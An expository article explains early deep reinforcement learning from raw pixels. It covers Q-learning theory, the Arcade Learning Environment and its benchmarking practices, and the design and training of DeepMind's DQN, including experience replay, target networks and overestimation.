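# Reinforcement learning from raw pixels: the early results and the Atari and ViZDoom benchmarks

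## What does learning from raw pixels mean, and why was it hard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. When the program learns from raw pixels, its only view of its surroundings is an image, a grid of colour values with no list of the objects in it. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers trained neural networks in this way to play video games, first on the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and then in Doom, a first-person shooter from 1993. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London company DeepMind, prompted this work. It trained one network design on seven Atari games, giving the network only the screen image, the changes in the score, a signal that the game had ended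 and the set of possible actions.

### States, observations and action values

The learning program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen image) and chooses an action (a joystick movement or a button press). The game then advances and produces a reward (the change in the score). The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation.

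A good policy has to look further than the next reward. Its aim is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ to the last step $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, usually a little below 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more a distant reward affects the current choice of action.

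The state is everything that determines what the game does next, and it usually includes more than the observation shows. A still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so two different states can produce the same picture. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing. If the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, at least in probabilities, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a function $p(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a function for the immediate reward or cost. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same structure, but the agent observes only part of the state.

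Playing Atari from the screen is a POMDP. Mnih and colleagues formally turned it into an MDP by treating the whole history of screens and actions as the state. Every game ends after finitely many steps, so the number of possible histories is enormous but finite, and the standard MDP theory applies. But histories of arbitrary length are awkward inputs for a network, so theirs received only the last four screens, which are enough to infer the ball's direction but not to recover an event from a minute ago.

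The quantity the network had to estimate is the action value, or Q-value. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, whatever policy $\pi$ it follows from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

An agent that knew $Q^*$ would have no need to plan, since it could take the action with the highest value in every state. The Bellman optimality equation gives a way to find these values:

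$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

In words: an action is worth the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow. The equation ties each step to the next, so an agent can learn something from a single step without waiting for the game to end. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does exactly this. After each step the agent revises its estimate:

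$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right]$$

Each update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards a new one, which combines the reward just received with the agent's own estimate for the next state. The method needs no model of the game's rules, and the agent can explore with random moves while it learns the values of the best policy. If the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ under mild conditions, which Riedmiller lists: the table is finite, the agent never stops trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks suitably over time.

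There are too many possible Atari screens, and even more possible histories of screens, to list in a table. The agent instead needs a function with adjustable weights that applies what it learns on one screen to similar screens. Before 2013, this function was usually a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as the positions of certain shapes, so the quality of those features limited how well the system could perform.

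A convolutional network learns its features instead. It slides small filters over the image, each a block of weights a few pixels wide. At every position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. This produces a map with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge or a small bright square. The weights stay the same across the whole image, so a filter that detects a ball in one corner also detects it in the others, and the network has far fewer weights to learn than if each position had its own. A second layer slides filters over the first layer's maps and responds to larger patterns. The last layers combine the maps into the output, which in DeepMind's network was one estimated Q-value per action. Training adjusts all the weights together, moving each slightly in the direction that reduces the output error.

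### Why deep learning did not simply carry over

By 2013 such neural networks had brought breakthroughs in image recognition, but Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that researchers widely thought them too slow and too inaccurate for games. He adds that many master's students who tried them anyway had confirmed this in their theses.

Mnih and colleagues gave several reasons why the training method used for image recognition does not suit games. The first is that the two provide different training signals. An image classifier learns from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled with the right answers. A game provides only a reward, a single number that is often zero, is noisy, and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, with no indication of which action that was.

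Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996) had already met a severe form of this problem when they taught a robot to shoot a ball into a goal, in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The reward was 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. When the simulated robot started from arbitrary positions, a week of computing produced no usable policy. Their analysis of a simplified case explains why. If the goal is $k$ steps away and the agent picks at random among $m$ actions at each step, it may need about $m^k$ attempts to reach the goal once, and that success informs only the value of the last step. They avoided the problem by starting the robot close to the goal and moving the start back as it improved, which in the simplified case cuts the worst case to about $m \times k$ attempts. However, this method requires knowing which positions are easy, and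 a learner that has only the screen and the score lacks that information.

The training data are a second difficulty. Most deep learning methods assume that training examples are independent of one another, but successive game screens are nearly identical. A network that trains on them in order gets almost the same example many times and then, abruptly, a different one. The data also change as the agent learns, because its policy affects which screens it reaches. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose highest-valued action is to move left, so its training data come mostly from the left side of the screen. If a small change in the weights makes moving right look better, the data shift to the right side. This feedback between the policy and the data can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy.

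A neural network is especially prone to this because it uses the same weights for every state. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but Riedmiller observed that adjusting a network for one state can alter the values of unrelated states and undo what the network had learned there. He thought this was the main reason step-by-step Q-learning with networks was slow and unreliable, typically taking tens of thousands of episodes. In Q-learning, unlike in image recognition, the target for each update includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so the target changes whenever the weights do.

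Researchers knew that learning could diverge, with estimates growing without limit, and DeepMind's researchers cited *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) for this danger. The paper's results are narrower than its reputation suggests, because they concern temporal-difference learning, a relative of Q-learning that predicts the long-run reward or cost of a process in which nobody chooses any actions. With linear approximators, the estimates converge if the training samples come from the process as it actually runs, but may diverge if states are sampled with other frequencies. For nonlinear approximators, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built one example that diverges, called it "somewhat contrived", and left open whether neural networks could do the same. Both warnings applied to Q-learning from pixels, because the network is nonlinear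 and the agent learns about the best policy from data produced by a different, more exploratory policy. Most researchers were cautious and kept to linear methods.

### Visual control before 2013

The great exception was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s. It used a neural network with a single hidden layer and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. Similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many came to think that backgammon was a special case because the dice force the program to explore and may also make the values vary smoothly from one position to the next. TD-Gammon also didn't have to interpret images. Its network received the board position directly, and in backgammon the board, the dice and whose turn it is make up the entire state.

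Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016), in the paper that introduced the Doom platform *ViZDoom*, count the soccer robots of Asada's group among the earliest cases of reinforcement learning from vision. Asada's group designed the visual processing by hand. They painted the ball red and the goal blue, and an image-processing program reduced each camera frame to one of 319 states, according to whether the ball was left, centre or right, whether it looked large, medium or small, and similar categories for the goal. Q-learning then only had to fill in a table with nine actions per state. The group trained the policy in simulation and tried it almost 100 times on the real robot, which scored in about 60% of attempts. In a comparison of the methods, a conventional controller that knew the camera's focal length and the robot's dimensions achieved 98.6%, against 78.5% for the learned policy.

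That robot illustrates the difference between state and observation. With a single state for "ball out of view", it wandered at random because it had no information about which way to turn. Its behaviour improved when the researchers split that state into "lost to the left" and "lost to the right". The current image does not show on which side the ball was lost, so the researchers had added memory by hand, for the one case where they saw it was needed.

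Riedmiller's neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ) made Q-learning with a network dependable, at least on small problems. The program stores every step it has experienced, computes a target for each from the current network, trains the network on the whole collection, and repeats. Keeping old experience in the training set prevents new updates from erasing what the network learned from it. In all 50 repetitions of a pole-balancing test, 200 short episodes of random pushes, about two minutes of real time, were enough to learn a successful controller. But a designer had already decided what mattered by giving the network just three numbers as input, the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the action. The computation needed for each training round also grows with the size of the collection, which is manageable for a thousand steps but becomes a serious problem for millions.

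*Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Lange and Riedmiller, 2010) used an autoencoder to reduce images to a few numbers without a human designer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. This one had 21 layers and more than 350,000 weights, and it compressed a noisy 900-pixel picture of a small maze into two numbers. A separate fitted Q algorithm then learned to reach the goal from those two numbers, and its best policy came within half a step of the optimum. The result was only slightly worse when the images came from a video camera pointed at a monitor displaying the maze. Sharing filters across image positions helped when data were scarce. With 155 training images, a classifier that had to identify the agent's square from the two numbers was wrong 36% of the time if the autoencoder used convolutional filters,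 and 75% of the time if each position had its own weights.

This approach is weak because its two halves are trained for different goals. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the image, and a ball of a few pixels hardly affects how well it does that, even though the ball matters most in Pong. Mnih and colleagues' main contrast with the earlier work was that errors in the Q-values trained the visual layers too, so those layers could learn whatever helps to tell good actions from bad.

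A group in Switzerland avoided the split by using evolutionary search, which tries many variants and keeps the better ones. Racing competitions in the simulator TORCS normally gave programs a small set of task-specific features. In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS*, Koutník, Cuccu and colleagues (2013) instead gave theirs the image stream from the driver's seat. Their recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, had over a million weights, too many to search directly in practice. The companion paper, *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), explains that the search varies a much smaller set of Fourier-type coefficients, from which a program computes the weights, much as a compressed file unpacks into a photograph. The method uses no action values and no gradients. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of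 the group, stressed in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the driver had learned vision and control together, without a separately trained visual stage.

### In what sense the 2013 result was a first

Mnih and colleagues presented their network as the first deep learning model to learn control policies successfully by reinforcement learning "directly from high-dimensional sensory input". Schmidhuber disputes this in *On Learning to Think* (2015), which describes the evolved racing driver in almost the same words, as the "first published Deep Learner" to do so. The racing papers did appear months earlier, so the dispute depends on what "deep" means. A recurrent network is deep if its repeated steps count as layers. But when Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez later put a convolutional network in front of a much smaller driver, they called that the first use of deep learning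 in evolutionary reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with calling the 2013 driver deep.

Lange and Riedmiller had earlier claimed the first successful reinforcement learning on real images without hand-made preprocessing or supervision. Their claim does not conflict with DeepMind's, because their autoencoder learned without using the rewards. Riedmiller also co-authored DeepMind's 2013 paper.

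The word "raw" is also slightly inexact, because DeepMind's program turned the screens grey, shrank them and cropped them to 84 by 84 pixels before the network received them. The claim still holds in a specific sense. None of the earlier systems had trained a convolutional network all the way from screen pixels to action values by gradient descent on the Q-learning error alone, and none had done so with the same design and settings across seven games.

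## Why did Atari 2600 games become the standard test?

DeepMind could train one network design on seven games because all seven already ran behind the same software interface, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which lets learning programs play Atari 2600 games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced ALE in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as both a platform and a way to test whether one algorithm can learn many different tasks without being adjusted to each. Most of the group worked at the University of Alberta, and the journal version followed in 2013.

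### How the environment works

The Atari 2600 went on sale in 1977. It has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, and a typical cartridge holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. ALE runs the games on Stella, a program that emulates the console on an ordinary computer. Emulators like Stella appeared in the 1990s for enthusiasts who wanted to keep playing without the original hardware, according to *CALE* (2024), the paper on a later version of ALE.

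The agent sends the emulator a joystick action and receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. In real time, the console produces 60 of these screens, or emulator frames, per second. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, which makes nine, and the fire button doubles that to 18 actions. For each game, a small piece of code reads the score and detects the end of play. The reward is the change in score from one frame to the next. Researchers can also cap the length of an episode, which is necessary in a few games. In Tennis, for example, an agent could play forever by never serving.

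This interface simplifies some of the games. Players originally controlled Pong and Breakout with a paddle, a dial that turned smoothly, but ALE replaces it with separate left and right actions, as Castro points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025).

ALE was also convenient for research. It could emulate up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times faster than real time. Programs could save and restore the emulator's complete state, which let them try an action, observe the result and go back.

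### Why old video games?

Researchers who test a general algorithm on the same few problems for long enough end up fitting it to them, and their results then don't show how much expert effort a new problem would take. To avoid this, Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble something an agent might face in practice, and created by someone else, so that the experimenters' own ideas did not shape them.

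The Atari 2600's catalogue met all three conditions. It had more than 500 games, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures, and professional designers had made them to challenge people. Existing reinforcement learning competitions did worse on the last condition because researchers supplied most of the tasks, which tended to reflect what the field was already studying. These competitions also usually gave the agent a short list of meaningful variables instead of an image.

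Pong shows how a test differs when someone other than the researcher designs it. Researchers had often written their own versions, with simple physics, five or six input variables and games of 200 to 1,000 steps. A game of Atari Pong can easily last 10,000 steps. Its paddle moves only on every other frame and responds so irregularly that predicting its position requires the last 18 actions. Real problems have quirks like these, which researchers would not have built into their own experiments.

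The hardware also kept the games simple enough that the group expected general Atari play to be achievable fairly soon. They suggested that if this succeeded, researchers could move on to the Commodore 64, then Nintendo's consoles, and eventually current machines.

### The first scores

The first ALE learners used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Where Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, Sarsa uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent really takes next, even a random one. The error in the current estimate is

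$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features and $\theta$ their weights. The agent shifts the weights of the active features in proportion to $\delta$. The version in these experiments, Sarsa(λ), also makes smaller corrections to features that were active a few steps earlier, so news of a reward travels back faster.

The group compared five sets of features. The simplest removed the static background, divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles, and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. A set called BASS used only eight colours but added every pair of features, so it could represent a green object in one place together with a red object in another. DISCO was designed to detect moving objects and track their positions and velocities. LSH used random projections to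 give similar-looking screens similar features. The fifth set used the 1,024 bits of console memory instead of the screen. These bits hold almost the entire state of the game, but to the group's surprise, the memory features did no better than the image features. The group concluded that the screen presents structure that is hard to extract from the bits.

The learning agents made a decision every five frames, or 12 times per second of play. Each practised for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning, and the group averaged the scores over 30 repetitions. The agents beat trivial strategies, such as random play or holding down one action, in 40 of 55 games. One exception was Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Holding down one action throughout scored 21.0, while the best learning agent scored 19.1.

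The group also tested planning, using ALE's ability to save and restore the game. Even with a perfect simulator, an agent cannot search exhaustively, because 18 actions at 60 frames per second give about $10^{75}$ possible sequences for a single second of play. A search method called UCT spends most of its simulations on moves that have turned out well so far and occasionally tries the rest. It looked up to 300 frames, or five seconds, ahead and needed about 15 seconds of computing per decision. Together, UCT and a simpler search method beat the learners and the trivial strategies in 49 of 55 games. The planners had the advantage of seeing the consequences of their moves in advance, but their results showed how much the learners could still improve. In Pong, for example, UCT won 21–0, while the best Sarsa agent lost by 19 points on average.

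A third family of players came from evolutionary search. *HyperNEAT-GGP* (Hausknecht, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2012) evolved players for Asterix and Freeway. Bellemare and colleagues objected that two games were too few to judge a general method. *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) then extended the work to 61 games and compared four evolutionary methods.

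Of the four methods, only HyperNEAT could handle pixels. It evolves a small network that takes the coordinates of two units in a much larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The search therefore doesn't have to vary the larger network's 900,000 weights individually. The Swiss group's racing driver similarly generated its weights from a few coefficients. HyperNEAT's pixel input was the screen reduced to 16 by 21 cells in eight colours. Another method, NEAT, did best overall, but it received the positions of objects that the researchers had identified by hand for each game.

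The table compares some of these results. The scores for random play, Sarsa and UCT come from Bellemare and colleagues, and the scores for evolved agents and the human records come from Hausknecht and colleagues.

| Game | Random | Best Sarsa | HyperNEAT (pixels) | NEAT (objects) | UCT search | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 43.6 | 364.4 | 825 |
| Pong | −20.9 | −19.0 | −17.4 | 15.2 | 21.0 | not listed |
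| Freeway | 0.0 | 19.1 | 29 | 30.8 | 0.4 | 34 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 250 | 1,251 | 1,481 | 2,718 | 42,905 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 665 | 716 | 944 | 5,132 | 205,210 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0 | 340 | 0 | 70,500 |

The evolved players scored better than Sarsa here, and the difference across the 55 shared games was statistically significant, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Each evolved score belongs to the champion of the final generation, while the Sarsa scores are averages over thousands of episodes. The evolved players also had three times as many practice episodes, and their games could last almost three times as long. HyperNEAT's scores from pixels were not significantly better than its scores when it received noise instead of the screen, which was possible because the games ran identically every time.

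The human column also needs careful reading, because whether a program plays "better than a human" depends almost entirely on which human it is compared with. Bellemare and colleagues had asked a beginner to play a few games, and the best Sarsa agent scored higher in all five for which they list the result. In Seaquest the beginner scored 156 points, while the record was more than a thousand times higher.

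Evolution beat the human record in Bowling, Kung-Fu Master and Video Pinball, using the simplest of the four methods and without pixel input. The Kung-Fu Master champion stood still and hit whoever came near. In three other games, evolved players found loops that would have earned unlimited points if the researchers had not capped the episodes. Using independently designed games therefore keeps the experimenters' bias out of the tasks, but it does not guarantee that a high score means playing the game as intended.

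### Tuning on some games, testing on others

Researchers choose some of a learning agent's settings, such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the size of the screen tiles. If they tune these settings on the same games they report, the scores overstate how well the method would do on a new game. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned these settings on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For the test set, they took the 381 Atari games then listed on Wikipedia, kept the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode and running in ALE, and drew 50 at random. They wrote that researchers would ideally run the test games once and change nothing afterwards.

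The split restricts only the researchers, since the agent still learned every test game from scratch over thousands of episodes. It measures whether a learning method works on a new game without expert help. It does not test whether an agent trained on one game can play another.

The group's results show why the split was useful. DISCO, the object detector, did reasonably well on the five tuning games, and would have seemed a sound method if it had been tested only on those. In Space Invaders it scored 239, close to the best feature set's 250. But it did much worse on the unseen games, averaging exactly zero in several, including Enduro and River Raid. Over the full set, it scored significantly worse than BASS in 48 games and better in only five.

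Testing on dozens of games creates a new difficulty, because 20 points is an excellent result in Pong and a terrible one in Seaquest. The group's answer was to rescale each score $s$ between a low and a high reference for that game:

$$z = \frac{s - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The results depend on both the reference scores and the method of averaging. On one such scale, LSH had a far higher mean score than the other feature sets, entirely because of the game Zaxxon, and the advantage vanished when the group took the median instead. The group also considered using human scores as references but had reservations, since people often play without trying to maximise points and bring knowledge that no program has. Most later researchers used human scores anyway.

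Five years later, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reported in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers had applied the tuning rule inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the entire suite, and some even optimised them separately for each game. Castro observed in 2025 that separate tuning games had become even less common. Settings can decide a comparison. In one case Castro cites, a method called SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow, a successor of DeepMind's network, in a test that allowed little playing time. When other researchers tuned Rainbow properly, it came out well ahead.

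The choice of games can have a similar effect. Training on the full collection takes a lot of computation, so many researchers report results on a subset, and *Atari-5* (2022) found no standard subset. When Castro compared Rainbow with DeepMind's original network, which one ranked higher could depend on the subset.

### How the platform spread

ALE was one of several proposals for testing general agents. It became popular because of DeepMind's success with it, above all the 2015 article in *Nature*, so its design is only part of the reason Atari became the standard. By 2017, according to Machado and colleagues, hundreds of papers had used it. *Atari-5* reports 2,295 citations for ALE in 2022, compared with 380 for DeepMind Lab and 166 for Procgen, two later benchmarks.

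Atari games became easier to adopt as a test in 2016, when OpenAI released Gym, a library that gave them and many other tasks the same interface, so an agent written for one could run on the rest with few changes. Most agents now access ALE through Gymnasium, Gym's successor, or one of several other libraries, but these do not all set up the games in the same way. By default, Gymnasium ends a training episode only when the game is over, while two other popular libraries end it at each lost life. Castro found that this choice can change scores a great deal.

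The list of games also varied between papers. DeepMind's 2015 article covered 49, and *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) still treated a set of 49 as the most common. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes the usual goal as human-level scores on as many of 57 games as possible, and Machado and colleagues wrote of a standard suite of 60. Average Atari scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same games.

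Once many methods had been tested on Atari games, researchers had a reason to test new ones there too, since they could compare the results. Castro adds that reviewers know the games and can judge the work more easily. The planned move to newer consoles never displaced Atari, though many researchers now consider ALE saturated, meaning that scores are hard to improve further.

The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for reinforcement learning, now maintains both ALE and Gymnasium. Its *ALE Release Notes* (2026) describe a May 2026 version that runs in a web browser and extends support for graphics processors. Another release, *ale-py 0.12.1* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2026), followed in August. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), whose *JAXtari* project rewrites the games to run faster, still call ALE the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

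Downloads give a rough measure of current use. DepScope's *ale-py* page lists 62,714 weekly downloads of the Python package, for a version that was current between July 2025 and May 2026. The number of users is certainly lower because, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to ale-py* page, such counts can include automated software tests and mirror sites.

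## How did the deep Q-network learn to play from the screen?

The deep Q-network (DQN), which made Atari games popular as a test, is a convolutional network that estimates the Q-value of every available action from the last few game screens. DeepMind described a first version in 2013. The version that other researchers copied appeared in *Nature* in February 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They trained a new network for each of 49 games, starting from random weights and using the same design and settings each time.

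### From the screen to the network's input

The Atari 2600 can display only a limited number of sprites, its movable objects, at once. Some games get around the limit by drawing certain objects only on even frames and others only on odd ones. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, gives the ghosts in Pac-Man as an example. A person sees a flicker, but a program that looks at a single frame may miss an enemy altogether. DeepMind's program therefore compared each frame with the one before it and kept the higher value of every pixel, so a bright object in either frame appeared in the result. (A dark object flickering over a bright background would disappear instead.)

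The program then kept only the luminance, or brightness, of each pixel and rescaled the image from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84. This reduced each screen from 33,600 coloured pixels to 7,056 brightness values. The 2013 version shrank the screen to 110 by 84 and cropped it to a square around the playing area, only because its convolution software required square images.

With a frame skip of 4, the agent chose an action, the emulator repeated it for four frames, and the agent then received a new screen. That makes 15 decisions per second of play. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent could play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. In 2013, a skip of 4 had hidden the lasers in Space Invaders from the agent because of the rate at which they blink, so the researchers used a skip of 3 for that game alone. The blogger yobibyte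 points out in *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* that taking the maximum over two frames removed the need for this exception.

Finally, the program stacked the last four processed screens into one input, because a single image does not show how things are moving. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the system, explained in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that these are the last four screens the agent received, not the last four emulator frames. One input therefore covers a little under a quarter of a second, and about half of the frames in that time never reach the network. Mnih and colleagues reported that stacks of three or five screens also worked, although Castro later found that the stack size and the frame skip can change DQN's scores considerably.

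### The layers of the network

The stride of a filter is the number of pixels it moves from one position to the next. A filter $f$ pixels wide that crosses an image $n$ pixels wide with stride $s$ fits in $(n-f)/s + 1$ positions. DQN has three convolutional layers, with filters 8, 4 and 3 pixels wide and strides of 4, 2 and 1, so their maps have these widths:

$$\frac{84-8}{4}+1 = 20, \qquad \frac{20-4}{2}+1 = 9, \qquad \frac{9-3}{1}+1 = 7$$

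The same figures determine the number of weights. Each filter spans all of its layer's input maps, so a filter in the first layer has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights. It also has a bias, a constant that it adds to the sum. The table's counts include both weights and biases for a game with all 18 actions.

| Layer | Design | Output | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four stacked screens | 84 × 84 × 4 | – |
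| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | one unit per action | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | | 1,693,362 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, by DeepMind's van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), gives a total of about 1.5 million parameters, fewer than these layer sizes imply.

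About 95% of the weights are in the fully connected layer, where each of the 512 units has a separate weight for each of the 3,136 numbers from the third convolution. Each of those numbers depends on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels, so the fully connected layer is the first that can combine distant parts of the screen, such as a paddle at the bottom and a ball near the top. The network replaces negative values with zero after every layer except the last. Without that step, the layers together would compute only a single weighted sum of the pixels.

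Some earlier Q-learning networks, including Riedmiller's, took the action as part of the input and returned one value, so comparing 18 actions meant running the network 18 times. DQN took only the screens as input and returned the values of all the actions in a single run. It had between 4 and 18 outputs, one for each action that had an effect in the game.

The 2013 network worked the same way but was smaller. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 256 units. By the same calculation, it had about 680,000 weights for 18 actions, about 40% as many as the later network.

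### One step of learning

During training, the program repeats the following cycle:

1. With probability ε (epsilon), the agent takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. This rule is known as epsilon-greedy.
2. The emulator repeats the action for four frames and returns the reward and a new screen.
3. The program stores the step in a memory. The record contains the stacked screens before the action, the action, the reward, and the stacked screens afterwards.
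4. The program draws 32 stored steps at random, computes a target value for each, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the targets.
5. At regular intervals, it copies the network's weights into a second network, the target network, which otherwise stays fixed.

Roderick and colleagues found that the original program updated the weights only after every fourth decision, not after every decision as the published pseudocode suggests. This saves a great deal of time because an update takes far longer than a decision.

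The quantity that training reduces is the average squared difference between target and estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{U(D)}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the target, $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta^-$ is the older weights in the target network. $U(D)$ means that every step in the memory $D$ is equally likely to be drawn. The stacks of screens before and after the action serve as the states $s$ and $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99 per decision. At 15 decisions per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 22% of its value, and a reward a minute away for about a ten-thousandth.

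Suppose a stored step earned a reward of 1, and the target network's highest value for the next screens is 2.0. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the current network values the chosen action at 2.5, the error is 0.48, and the update adjusts all the weights slightly to raise this output. The learning rate was only 0.00025, so one update usually closes part of the gap. The stored step does not show what the other actions would have led to, so their outputs have no targets. Their values may still shift, because all the outputs depend on the same earlier layers.

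If the step had ended the game, there would be no future reward, so the target would be just the reward, 1. The error would then be −1.5, and the update would lower the estimate.

### What experience replay prevents

Storing past steps and training on random samples of them is called experience replay. Long-Ji Lin had proposed it in the early 1990s, mainly to spread information about a reward to earlier steps more quickly. In DQN it also dealt with the two problems DeepMind had identified in the training data. The 32 steps in a random sample mostly come from different moments in different games, so they are much less alike than successive screens. When the agent changes its policy, the training data change only gradually, because most of the memory still comes from earlier policies.

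Replay also makes better use of each step. The program draws 32 samples for every four new decisions, so it uses each stored step about eight times on average before deleting it. A DQN update covers only 32 steps however large the memory is, unlike a training round in Riedmiller's neural fitted Q iteration.

Experience replay restricts the choice of learning algorithm. Most of the stored actions come from older policies, so Sarsa would learn partly about choices the agent no longer makes. Q-learning avoids this problem because it can learn about the best policy from actions chosen by other policies.

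The memory held the last million decisions, or about 18.5 hours of play. At one byte per pixel, a processed screen takes 84 × 84 = 7,056 bytes, so a million screens take about 7 gigabytes if the program stores each screen once and assembles the stacks when it needs them. Each record refers to two stacks of four screens, and storing all eight screens separately for every record would take about 56 gigabytes.

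Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their replay memory was crude. It deleted the oldest steps whether or not they were useful, and a step with a rare reward was no more likely to be drawn for training than one in which nothing happened. They suggested favouring the steps from which the network could learn most, and researchers soon developed this idea into prioritised replay.

### What the target network prevents

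In Q-learning, the target includes the network's own estimate for the next screens. Those screens look much like the current ones, so an update that raises one value often raises the other. Suppose the example above had no separate target network, and an unusually large update raised the estimate from 2.5 to 2.8 but also raised the best next value from 2.0 to 2.3. The new target would be 1 + 0.99 × 2.3 = 3.277, and the error would be 0.477, almost the same as before. The estimate and the target can keep rising together, and the policy may oscillate or the values may grow without limit. With a target network, the target would stay at 2.98 and the error would fall to 0.18.

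The 2013 program lacked this safeguard. Mnih and colleagues' loss function that year used weights from a previous iteration, but their pseudocode computed the targets from the current weights. The 2015 program copied its weights to the target network every 10,000 steps, though descriptions differ on what a step is. In the main text of the *Nature* article, a step is an update of the network. In the article's pseudocode and in van Hasselt and colleagues' description, it is a step of play, and there are four of those per update. By the second definition, the target network stayed fixed for about 11 minutes of play at a time.

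Neither replay nor the target network guarantees that learning will converge. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the instability to a combination that Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad: function approximation, targets that contain the learner's own estimates, and data from a different policy. DQN has all three, and replay increases the third by training the network on old data. DeepMind had no proof that training would converge, but it saw no divergence in its 2013 experiments.

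Even with a target network, the targets tend to be too high because they use the highest of several uncertain estimates. If three actions are each worth 2.0 and the network estimates 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the target will use 2.2. The next update passes this excess back to the preceding state. van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess with $m$ equally good actions is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or 0.89 with 18 actions. They found that DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores fell as the estimates became extremely high.

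Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. It made learning much more stable in those two games, so they attributed the instability to overestimation rather than to the general danger of combining Q-learning with neural networks. A DQN training run can therefore go wrong even if its values don't grow forever.

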